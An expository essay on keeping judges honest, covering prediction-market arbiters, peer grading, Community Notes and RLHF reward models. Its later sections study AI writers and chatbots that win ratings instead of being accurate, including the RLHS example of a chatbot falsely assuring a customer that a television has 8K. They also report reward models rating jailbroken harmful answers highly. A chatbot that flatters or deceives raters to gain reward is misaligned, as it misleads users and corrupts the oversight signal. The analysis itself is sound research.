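In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) accept that arbiters may have bets and ask how much it would cost to keep them honest. Their design makes two changes to a simple majority vote.

First, each share pays the fraction of a dollar equal to the fraction of arbiters who vote "yes", so it pays 70 cents if seven out of ten do. With *m* arbiters, one vote can change the payout by at most 1/*m* dollars per share, whereas under majority rule it can sometimes change it by a full dollar. An arbiter with *n* shares therefore gains at most *n*/*m* dollars by lying, which is $10 for someone with 100 shares on a panel of ten.

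Second, the organisers use a form of peer prediction, paying each arbiter for matching another chosen at random. Let *a* be the chance that the other arbiter saw evidence for "yes" if you did, and *b* the chance that they saw evidence for "yes" if you saw evidence for "no". The difference, *d* = *a* − *b*, measures the strength of the signal. Let *c* be the midpoint between *a* and *b*. Two arbiters who both vote "yes" each receive *k*(1 − *c*), two who both vote "no" each receive *kc*, and two who disagree receive nothing. The organisers choose *k*, which scales the payments.

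Now take an arbiter who owns *n* "yes" shares but has seen evidence for "no". If the others are honest, her peer votes "no" with probability 1 − *b*, so an honest vote earns her (1 − *b*)*kc* on average. A false "yes" earns *bk*(1 − *c*). The difference in favour of honesty is

(1 − *b*)*kc* − *bk*(1 − *c*) = *k*(*c* − *b*) = *kd*/2.

Lying raises the value of her shares by *n*/*m*. Honesty is therefore her best choice when *kd*/2 is at least *n*/*m*, or

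*k* ≥ 2*n*/(*md*).

This is the condition that Freeman and colleagues prove. The table applies it to ten arbiters with up to 100 shares each.

| Signal strength, *d* | Smallest *k* that keeps arbiters honest | Upper limit on total payments, *mk* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $25 | $250 |
| 0.5 | $40 | $400 |
| 0.2 | $100 | $1,000 |

To check the first row, suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so that *c* is 0.5. With *k* at $25, an honest "no" earns $11.25. A false "yes" also earns $11.25, with $1.25 from the matching payment and $10 from the shares. With any larger *k*, the honest "no" earns more.

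Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total payment. Each has less influence and needs a smaller payment, but there are more of them to pay. The number of votes each person has matters more. If votes depended on tokens, as they do at UMA, an arbiter with a quarter of the tokens could move the payout by 25 cents per share, and the $25 in the first row would have to rise to $62.50.

The midpoint *c* addresses a weakness in an earlier payment rule, which used the market's closing price instead. In an example from the paper, traders bet on whether the Democratic candidate is ahead in the polls. A tenth of the arbiters read only conservative sources, which always report "no", and another tenth read only liberal sources, which always report "yes". The market closes at 89 cents. An arbiter who sees that the Democrat is ahead can put the chance that another arbiter also reports "yes" at no more than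 90%, so under the old rule she earns only 0.01*k* more by reporting honestly than by lying. If *b* is 10%, the midpoint rule raises that difference to 0.4*k*, whichever answer she sees.

Freeman and colleagues would fund the payments from trading fees. In the worst case, an arbiter buys all his shares at the lowest possible price. In that case, if no arbiter can spend more than 0.1% of the money in the market, their formula requires a fee of about 4.6% when *d* is 1 (the paper rounds this to 4%) and about 10.5% when *d* is 0.2. Under milder assumptions, with each person trading only once, they find that a fee of about 5% can be enough even when *d* is 0.3.

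A basketball result has a *d* close to 1, because anyone who looks it up expects everyone else to find the same answer. The paper's example of a weak signal is whether a presidential candidate will lie in a debate. The Zelenskyy market would probably have had a weak signal too. So the organisers have to pay most for honesty on the questions that people are most likely to dispute, and they have to estimate *d* before they can set the payment.

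A payment of the right size makes honesty an arbiter's best choice when the others are honest, but the arbiters could also agree to vote "yes" every time. With the numbers above, each would then earn $12.50 from the matching payment instead of the $11.25 they would earn by voting honestly. Like other forms of peer prediction, the payments also reward honest arbiters when they all make the same mistake.

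The design also assumes a limit on what each arbiter can bet, and it needs each arbiter to be a real person with one vote. Freeman and colleagues suggest assigning arbiters only after trading ends, so that nobody can buy shares in a market knowing they will judge it. Polymarket could do this without adopting fractional payouts, though random assignment would be difficult while voters are anonymous and can split their tokens among many wallets.

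### Reviewing the vote afterwards

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (November 2026) proposes a different remedy. It keeps the all-or-nothing payout and the token vote, but lets anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and ask for a trusted review. If the reviewer agrees, the people who backed the vote lose their stake, and the money compensates the traders who lost out.

The threat works only if voters have enough to lose. Before each vote, the protocol estimates how much an attacker could gain from a false result, based on the value of the outstanding bets. It then offers rewards to attract voters, and holds the vote only if controlling it would require a stake at least as large as that gain. If an attacker could gain $1 million and needed half the votes, voters would have to commit at least $2 million in total.

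In a simulation with past Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets that the protocol accepted needed rewards of no more than about $20 when checking the evidence was cheap, and below $500 when it was expensive. These figures exclude markets that failed to attract enough stake, and nobody has yet tested the design with real attackers.

The review would have helped with the mineral deal. A reviewer could have looked for an agreement, found none, and taken the stake of everyone who voted "yes". Voters who expect this have to forecast the reviewer's decision as well as each other's votes. On a question of plain fact, the easiest way to forecast that decision is to check the fact. A rarely used reviewer can therefore improve many votes, much as a few random checks can improve many forecasts.

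It is less clear how a reviewer should handle the suit dispute. The proposal would punish "objectively incorrect" votes, and there may have been none. If the reviewer picks the other reading, voters lose money for a reasonable interpretation, and future voters will try to predict how the reviewer will read the contract. Such disputes need clearer contracts or a refund. The design also requires an independent, trusted reviewer, which Polymarket's reliance on token holders was meant to avoid.

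### Language models as arbiters

A language model has no tokens or bets to lose, so it might make a good replacement for the voters. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. They told each model to search only for information available before UMA's decision and to apply the market's official rules. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

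| Model | Agreement with UMA |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o with search | 71.43% |

Wen and colleagues treat UMA's verdict as the "ground truth", so these figures measure agreement with UMA. In the mineral deal case, a model would lose a point for reading the news correctly and gain one for repeating UMA's mistake.

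DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 questions. Suppose that every question had a right answer and that UMA got 13 (5%) wrong. DeepSeek's true accuracy would then be 94.6% if it was right on all 13, and 84.6% if it made the same 13 mistakes. An independent expert could check which side was right on the 27 disagreements, but would also have to sample the other 232 questions to catch errors that the model and the voters shared.

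High agreement can also come from easy cases or from hints about the vote. If many of the disputes were as routine as premature proposals, a model could score well and still be useless on the hard ones. Its searches might also have turned up market prices or reports of how the vote was going, and a model that relied on those would be copying the voters.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from the wording of the rules which questions would be disputed. The best of the four models was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes arise mostly from later events and conflicting reports, which would limit how many disputes careful drafting could prevent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

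Kota's thesis tests AI models as judges, which have less of a conflict of interest than bettors who vote on their own markets. Three models answered 1,189 questions from Kalshi, and their answers were compared with Kalshi's own resolutions. The best single model matched 82.42% of them. Combining all three models' answers raised this only to 83.43%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated each other first, the match rate fell to about 76%, because models that were confidently wrong talked the others out of correct answers.

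Kota suggests letting models settle a question only when all three agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. The models agreed this way on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.87% of those. If their combined answer was right on 83.43% of all the questions, it was right on only about 71% of the rest. Models could probably settle routine disputes over timing, but a question like the one about the suit would still need a person.

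An arbiter with no bets also has to rely on reports that bettors may try to change. Benzinga describes the case of Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, whose report on an Iranian strike meant that one side of a Polymarket bet would lose. Bettors sent him threats, including one that blamed him for a coming loss of $900,000. If he had changed the story, an honest human or machine arbiter that trusted it would have settled the market in their favor.

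## Peer grading and Community Notes

Students in large online courses often grade one another's work, and users of the social media site X rate one another's fact-checks. Unlike Polymarket's voters, they usually have no money at stake in the outcome. But organisers decide whose judgments to trust largely by comparing them with other participants' judgments.

### Estimating a student's bias

*Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) studied two runs of a Stanford human-computer interaction course on Coursera. About 7,200 students made 13,972 submissions and gave 63,199 grades. Four classmates graded each submission, and the course used the median of their grades.

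Piech and colleagues tried to improve on the median by assuming that

grade = true score + grader's bias + noise.

Bias is the number of points by which a student tends to mark too high or too low. Reliability is one divided by the variance of the noise, so consistent graders have high reliability. Because the true scores and the biases must each be estimated from the other, a computer can start with guesses for both and update them in turn until they stop changing much.

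Each student gives only a few grades, so the model is cautious about calling anyone biased. Suppose biases have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has one of 10. If a student's five grades average 9 points above the estimated true scores, her estimated bias is

9 × (5/10²)/(5/10² + 1/5²) = 5 points.

The model puts the other 4 points down to chance.

The best version of the model also gave more weight to graders whose own work scored well. It cut the typical error from 7.95 to 5.30 percentage points in the first run of the course, and from 6.43 to 4.73 in the second. Correcting for bias alone produced 95% of the improvement.

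These errors measure the distance from the average student grade, not from a teacher's grade. For each assignment, staff graded three to five submissions and added them to the students' grading piles, where each received about 160 peer grades. Piech and colleagues then tested how well four of those grades could predict the average of them all. They treated the student average as the "true" grade because they thought disagreements with staff mostly came from an ambiguous marking guide. The test therefore shows that a few students' grades can approximate the average of many. The paper cites an earlier estimate that 43% of submissions in the course received a peer grade more than 10 points from the staff grade, with some as much as 70 points away.

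The model can't correct a bias that everyone shares. If all the students grade 5 points too high, adding 5 to every true score explains the grades just as well as adding 5 to every bias. The model assumes that biases average zero, so the extra points end up in its estimates of the true scores. Staff grades could reveal the problem, and Piech and colleagues suggest using them to identify students who grade like the instructors.

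*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) compared peer grades with those of teaching assistants and found that models of students' bias and reliability did no better than simple baselines. The assistants graded consistently, so noise in their grades probably doesn't explain the result. In that course, students' unreliability caused more error than their biases did, and unreliability is harder to correct.

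### Spot checks by a trusted grader

Students also need a reason to grade carefully. Rewarding them for matching their classmates' grades is a form of peer prediction, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this can make the problem worse. Students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade by length, their grades will match perfectly without anyone reading the essays.

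Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment rule based only on the students' reports can prevent this, unless the organiser knows in advance how the students' impressions are related. Such a rule can detect that reports agree, but not whether they agree about length or quality. For any such rule, there are situations in which all the students do better by using an easy cue such as length.

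The alternative is to have a teaching assistant check some grades at random. Students earn more for matching the assistant when there is a check, and get a flat reward otherwise. Careful grading is worthwhile if the chance of a check is at least

cost of effort/(checked reward for careful grading − checked reward for skimming).

Suppose half the essays are good, half are weak, and length has nothing to do with quality. A student whose grading is checked earns 10 points for matching the assistant, who is always right. Careful readers match 90% of the time and average 9 points per check, while students who go by length average 5. If careful reading takes effort worth 1 point, the assistant has to check 1/(9 − 5), or 25%, of the grades to make careful reading worthwhile.

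Now replace the flat reward with 10 points for agreeing with a classmate. If everyone else goes by length, a student who does the same earns 10 points on each unchecked essay, and a careful reader earns 5. With a chance *p* of a check, careful reading pays only if

9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) − 1 ≥ 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which requires checking two-thirds of the grades. At any rate above 48%, the students would all earn more if they all read carefully, but until the rate reaches 67% nobody gains by being the first to switch. The checks have to overcome the reward for agreeing as well as the cost of reading.

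Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed in any scheme of this type they knew of. They compare numbers of checks, not the total reward given out. They also assume that the trusted grader makes only random errors. If teaching assistants favoured long essays too, students would learn from spot checks to do the same. Two of the three researchers had already helped run a system with flat rewards and spot checks in a large class for three years, and they report that it worked well.

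### Crowdworkers and Halloween sweets

A 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao and colleagues, described in *Trick or Treat*, shows how easily online workers can coordinate on false reports. Workers were told to imagine children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two kinds. In one, 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest gummy bears, and in the other, 70% were M&M's. Each player privately received a sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid them according to how their claims compared.

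After a tutorial and a quiz, 1,988 workers played 861 games, most with 20 rounds. Each earned a dollar for taking part, plus their average payment per round. The researchers tried four peer-prediction rules, each with an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth.

| Payment rule | Most common uninformative result | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Three players; $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears | All claim M&M's (46% of games) | 5% at most |
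| Three players; $1.50 for matching on either | All claim gummy bears (36%) | Under 4% |
| Four players; anyone can gain by breaking a unanimous claim | Claims that look random (11%) | None |
| Four players; 15 cents each for a unanimous claim | All claim M&M's (under 2%) | None |

Under the first rule, honest players could expect to earn 91 cents a round, compared with $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. Under the second, both kinds of collusion paid the same. Players seem to have settled on gummy bears because 55% of the sweets were gummy bears, so even honest players claimed them more often. The other two rules made simple collusion difficult or unprofitable, but this didn't make the players honest.

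In another 411 games, each worker played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth every time. The difference is large, but the payment rule may not be its only cause, because these workers also couldn't see anyone else's claims. Unlike grading an essay, telling the truth in these games took no effort.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot on Twitter, now X. Contributors write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings give it "helpful" status. To decide this, X looks for agreement between contributors who usually disagree, because a simple majority would let the larger political camp decide.

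Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's general generosity, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the two viewpoints have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, accounts for what the other terms don't explain. The algorithm learns these values from the ratings by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. It has no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, but the viewpoints it finds correlate closely with politics.

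To be published, a note must have an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further tests. Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and a *μ* + *i*ᵤ of 0.4. Ignoring the penalty, two notes might score as follows.

| | Average rating from +1 raters | Average rating from −1 raters | Viewpoint, *f*ₙ | Helpfulness, *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
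| Broadly liked note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

If 90% of the raters are on the +1 side, the partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.92 against 0.90. The formula still gives it only 0.2, because viewpoint explains most of its support.

The penalty makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine neutral ratings. A note that would eventually score 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other main test, about a third would qualify if they kept getting similar ratings. About 9% of all notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post.

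Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have published 35,945 more notes. It would also make X's past decisions the standard for new notes, so a mistake by earlier raters could lead to similar mistakes.

### What agreement across viewpoints leaves in

The formula removes shared bias that pulls political camps in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that both camps make. If a note relies on an outdated medical study that everyone trusts, both sides might rate it 0.9, and it would get the same 0.5 as the accurate note in the table. This is the same problem as with the generous graders, since the model counts whatever all the judges share as quality. The formula also has only one viewpoint scale, so it could miss a bias based on something else,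 such as nationality.

Community Notes also makes the opposite mistake of hiding true notes that one camp refuses to accept, because their ratings look just like those of partisan notes. Requiring agreement therefore probably does more to make published notes accurate than to get notes onto more misleading posts.

Contributors also have an incentive to predict a note's final status. Under the rules quoted by Social Media Today, a contributor's "Rating Impact" rises when an early rating matches the status the note later receives, and falls when the rating is the opposite of that status. New contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, X later extended this requirement to existing contributors on the grounds that it had greatly improved the average note.

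This is a mild version of the incentive facing UMA's voters. Someone who thinks a note is accurate but expects it to fail risks losing standing by rating it helpful. She can protect herself by not rating it, but then the note loses an honest vote. According to Community Notes' documentation, only ratings made before a note gets its status count towards a rater's helpfulness score, so people can't build a good record by copying results. They can still build one by rating only notes with an obvious outcome.

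Raters can have political stakes too. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes, and a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could block the notes it targeted.

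Someone outside the system has to check whether notes are true. Allen and colleagues did this in 2024 for notes on Covid-19 vaccines, and medical professionals judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. This is strong evidence of accuracy on a topic with good reference sources. Other studies found that notes agree with professional fact-checkers far more often than not, but the agreement is only partly independent because notes on familiar falsehoods often build on those fact-checkers' work.

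### AI writers that predict the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training a language model to write notes, using the helpfulness score as its reward. X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. People still rate the notes, and AI notes carry a label.

The Community Notes team, now part of SpaceXAI, built the largest AI writer, called the "Community Writer." *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this writer uses predicted ratings at nearly every stage.

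1. One model predicts which posts will get a helpful note.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the post and draft notes. The team trained one of them on what raters had previously found helpful.
3. Another model predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful, and rejects it if not. Other filters look for past mistakes and check the note's sources against screenshots.
4. Once three ratings are in, a further model can delete a note that looks likely to fail.

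X also limits how much an AI can submit, according to its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes)/all notes.

A writer with 25 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 70 undecided has a hit rate of 20%, which allows 500 notes a day. At 10%, the limit is 50, so a writer who predicts the raters well can write many more notes.

By that standard the Community Writer is very successful. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Some of this efficiency comes from deleting weak notes early, although deleted notes still count against its limit. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human-written note, which suggests that much of its work adds to what human writers cover.

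Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a more controlled comparison with their own AI writer. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human notes. But X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes often came late and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

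Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters also credited the AI notes more often with neutral language and good sources.

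Letting people help AI write notes has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced "collaborative" notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that revision raised the notes' scores, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. One likely reason is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and most people who rated the first version didn't rate the second.

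All these results measure what raters think of the notes. This is a particular limitation for the Community Writer, because its models learn to predict helpful status and its success is measured by the same status. If it learned that a confident tone or a familiar source wins over both camps, its hit rate would rise whether or not its notes became more accurate. The source checks offer some protection, and so do the many raters who follow the links. A better test would have experts check a random sample of AI and human notes, including those that raters rejected or the Community Writer deleted, without knowing who wrote them.

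## What a reward model learns from human ratings

X's Community Writer uses predicted ratings to decide which notes to submit. In RLHF, developers use predicted ratings to train the chatbot itself. The reward model that makes these predictions usually learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

### From comparisons to rewards

The standard way to turn these comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

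P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

When responses A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities the same.

Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, using the logarithmic score. If 70% of raters prefer A and the model predicts a share of *q*, its expected loss is

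−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The fitted gap between the rewards is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether A is correct. If A gives a patient the wrong dose in a reassuring tone and 70% of raters prefer it, it gets the same 0.85 advantage as a correct answer that 70% prefer. A reward model is therefore a forecast of ratings, and that forecast can be accurate even when the answer raters prefer is wrong.

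The formula also assumes that preferences add up. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two gaps sum to 1.69, which implies that 84% prefer A to C. The assumption is reasonable when everyone is looking for roughly the same thing and sometimes misjudges it, but less so when people want different things.

### One reward for different standards

A 70–30 split might mean that everyone found the choice close, that 30% of the raters made a mistake, or that 30% have different needs. The fitted reward gap is 0.85 in each case. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

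In their example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and the raters are mostly from high-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters lose one unit of benefit from reading about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they can now afford college. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average, but the reward model will favour leaving it out by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, because the comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, not how much it mattered.

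Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B's Borda count is 70% and A's is 60%, so B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A.

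| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if C had been left out, A would have won, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on which weaker answers the raters saw.

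Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. A contractor who rates answers for strangers has little reason to do this. The risk is more realistic when a chatbot learns from its own users, who might organise as the Telegram subscribers did against a Community Note.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit, as we would want. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

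The researchers tested the problem on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on everything. The combined model had to trade helpfulness against harm, although nobody had asked the raters to make that tradeoff.

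The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Developers can then favour answers that do well even at the low end of the range, where a helpful but harmful answer should do badly. This cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How often raters agree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that include each rater's individual judgments. Raters had opposing preferences that were more than slight on 39% of the answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

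Most of these disagreements don't look like mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample by cause, answer length played a part in about four in ten cases, and unclear prompts in about two in ten. Factual errors and other defects played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. More ratings would reduce random error, but they wouldn't settle whether a good answer should have 50 words or 350.

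People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they picked the same answer 68% of the time. When they had initially preferred an answer only slightly, the figure was 59%, not far from chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to answers to similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical rater's scores were at least 15 points apart for more than half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be justified, since the prompts weren't identical.

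Published agreement rates can look much better than this because of how developers clean the data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after reviewers checked the ratings, and to 0.79 after filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for a newer Nvidia dataset, but its developers collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart.

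Suppose five people rate a pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. Only the closest three ratings, 1, 2 and 2, are kept, so the final label is that the second answer is better. Two of the five people preferred the first answer, but the dataset's agreement score is calculated from the remaining three ratings and shows near-unanimity. This filtering usefully removes careless ratings, but it also removes careful ratings from people with unusual opinions.

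Keeping only the majority's choice has a similar effect. If 70% of people prefer A and three of them vote on each such pair, the majority will pick A 78% of the time, and the fitted gap between the two scores will grow from 0.85 to 1.29. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers too far apart when raters disagreed. In one model, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the winner and still 1.22 points when they were divided. Training on every individual rating didn't fix this, so these models didn't even forecast ratings very well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who chose each answer and predicts the spread of opinion as well as its average.

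### Choosing and checking the raters

Developers need to exclude raters who click at random, and without a correct answer to check against, they mostly check for agreement. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and with experts as two standard screening criteria. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds tasks with known answers, and contracts that compare raters with one another, such as the peer-prediction payments of Miller and colleagues.

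In an early example, OpenAI had freelancers pick the best of four texts for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and the data company Scale AI handled quality control. Scale had a few trusted raters label many examples and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) presents this method as a way to maintain quality without having raters check each other's work.

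The freelancers still judged summaries differently from the researchers. Two freelancers picked the same summary 46% of the time, a freelancer and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. Guessing would give 25%. The paper suggests that some freelancers mainly checked whether a summary copied its source, which is a quick way to make sure it's accurate. Relying on the same easy cue could have led them to agree with one another.

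*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's methods in more detail for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI screened contractors partly by whether their rankings, and their judgments of what counted as sensitive, matched those of its researchers. The cutoff was roughly 75% agreement. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening didn't produce a more uniform group.

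The researchers' own judgments are a noisy standard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, two researchers comparing summaries agreed only 73% of the time. Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when it collected InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on the earlier ratings would have learned to favor helpfulness over truthfulness.

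When raters' jobs depend on agreement, their labels become partly forecasts of other labels. Like a UMA voter, a rater who cares only about passing the check should pick the answer she expects to match the reference label, even if she thinks it is wrong. Her incentive to do this is probably weaker than the voter's, because she usually doesn't know which items are checks, and giving her honest opinion may be the easiest way to pass. But even when every rater is honest, selecting them by agreement can have a similar effect, because those who remain are the ones whose judgments resemble the reference labels.

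How much this matters depends on who provides the reference labels. If they come from doctors who have checked the dose, matching them brings the ratings closer to the truth. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one team that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed strongly with experts. Matching labels from other hurried raters could instead reinforce a shared preference for confident answers. Scale AI's *building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* reports that, for the company's hardest questions, experts discuss disagreements until they reach a consensus, and another person then reviews the result. One expert can sway another in these discussions, but if a question has a definite solution, an expert who has found it should usually be able to show why it is correct.

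Ratings can also vary with the company that collects them. In Nvidia's newer dataset, Scale AI's raters often called one answer clearly better, while raters at another company, Translated, more often gave hedged judgments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

Many raters also lack the time to establish what is true. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces part of a Guardian report in which a contractor rating Google's AI products describes having ten minutes per task. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes guidelines given to some raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." The training documents included an example about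 doses of a blood pressure drug.

It's hard to tell how common any of these practices are today. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found that OpenAI described the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) found solid documentation of the raters in only nine of 50 papers. In one Anthropic project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language research published from 2018 to 2025, concludes that the field still has no consistent standards for reporting who the raters are or how researchers check their work.

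### Rating advice before its results

Even careful raters with plenty of time usually score advice before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these raters are forecasting the results, and that the AI's words can sway the forecast.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. One that has it is worth 1 to her and one without it is worth −1. The shop has no information on whether a certain model has 8K, and half of such models do. If the chatbot tells her this, she expects a value of 0 from buying the television. If the chatbot instead assures her without evidence that it has 8K, and she becomes 95% confident, she expects 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. She then gives the chatbot a better rating, although the television is still worth 0 to her on average.

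If she rated the chatbot after unpacking the television, the false assurance would no longer raise its rating. But waiting for real results is slow, and bad advice could hurt people in the meantime. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results, using a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

1. The chatbot advises a real or simulated customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
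3. A second model, the world model, simulates what happens next. It must do so independently of what the chatbot told the customer.
4. The rater sees the simulated result and then judges the advice.

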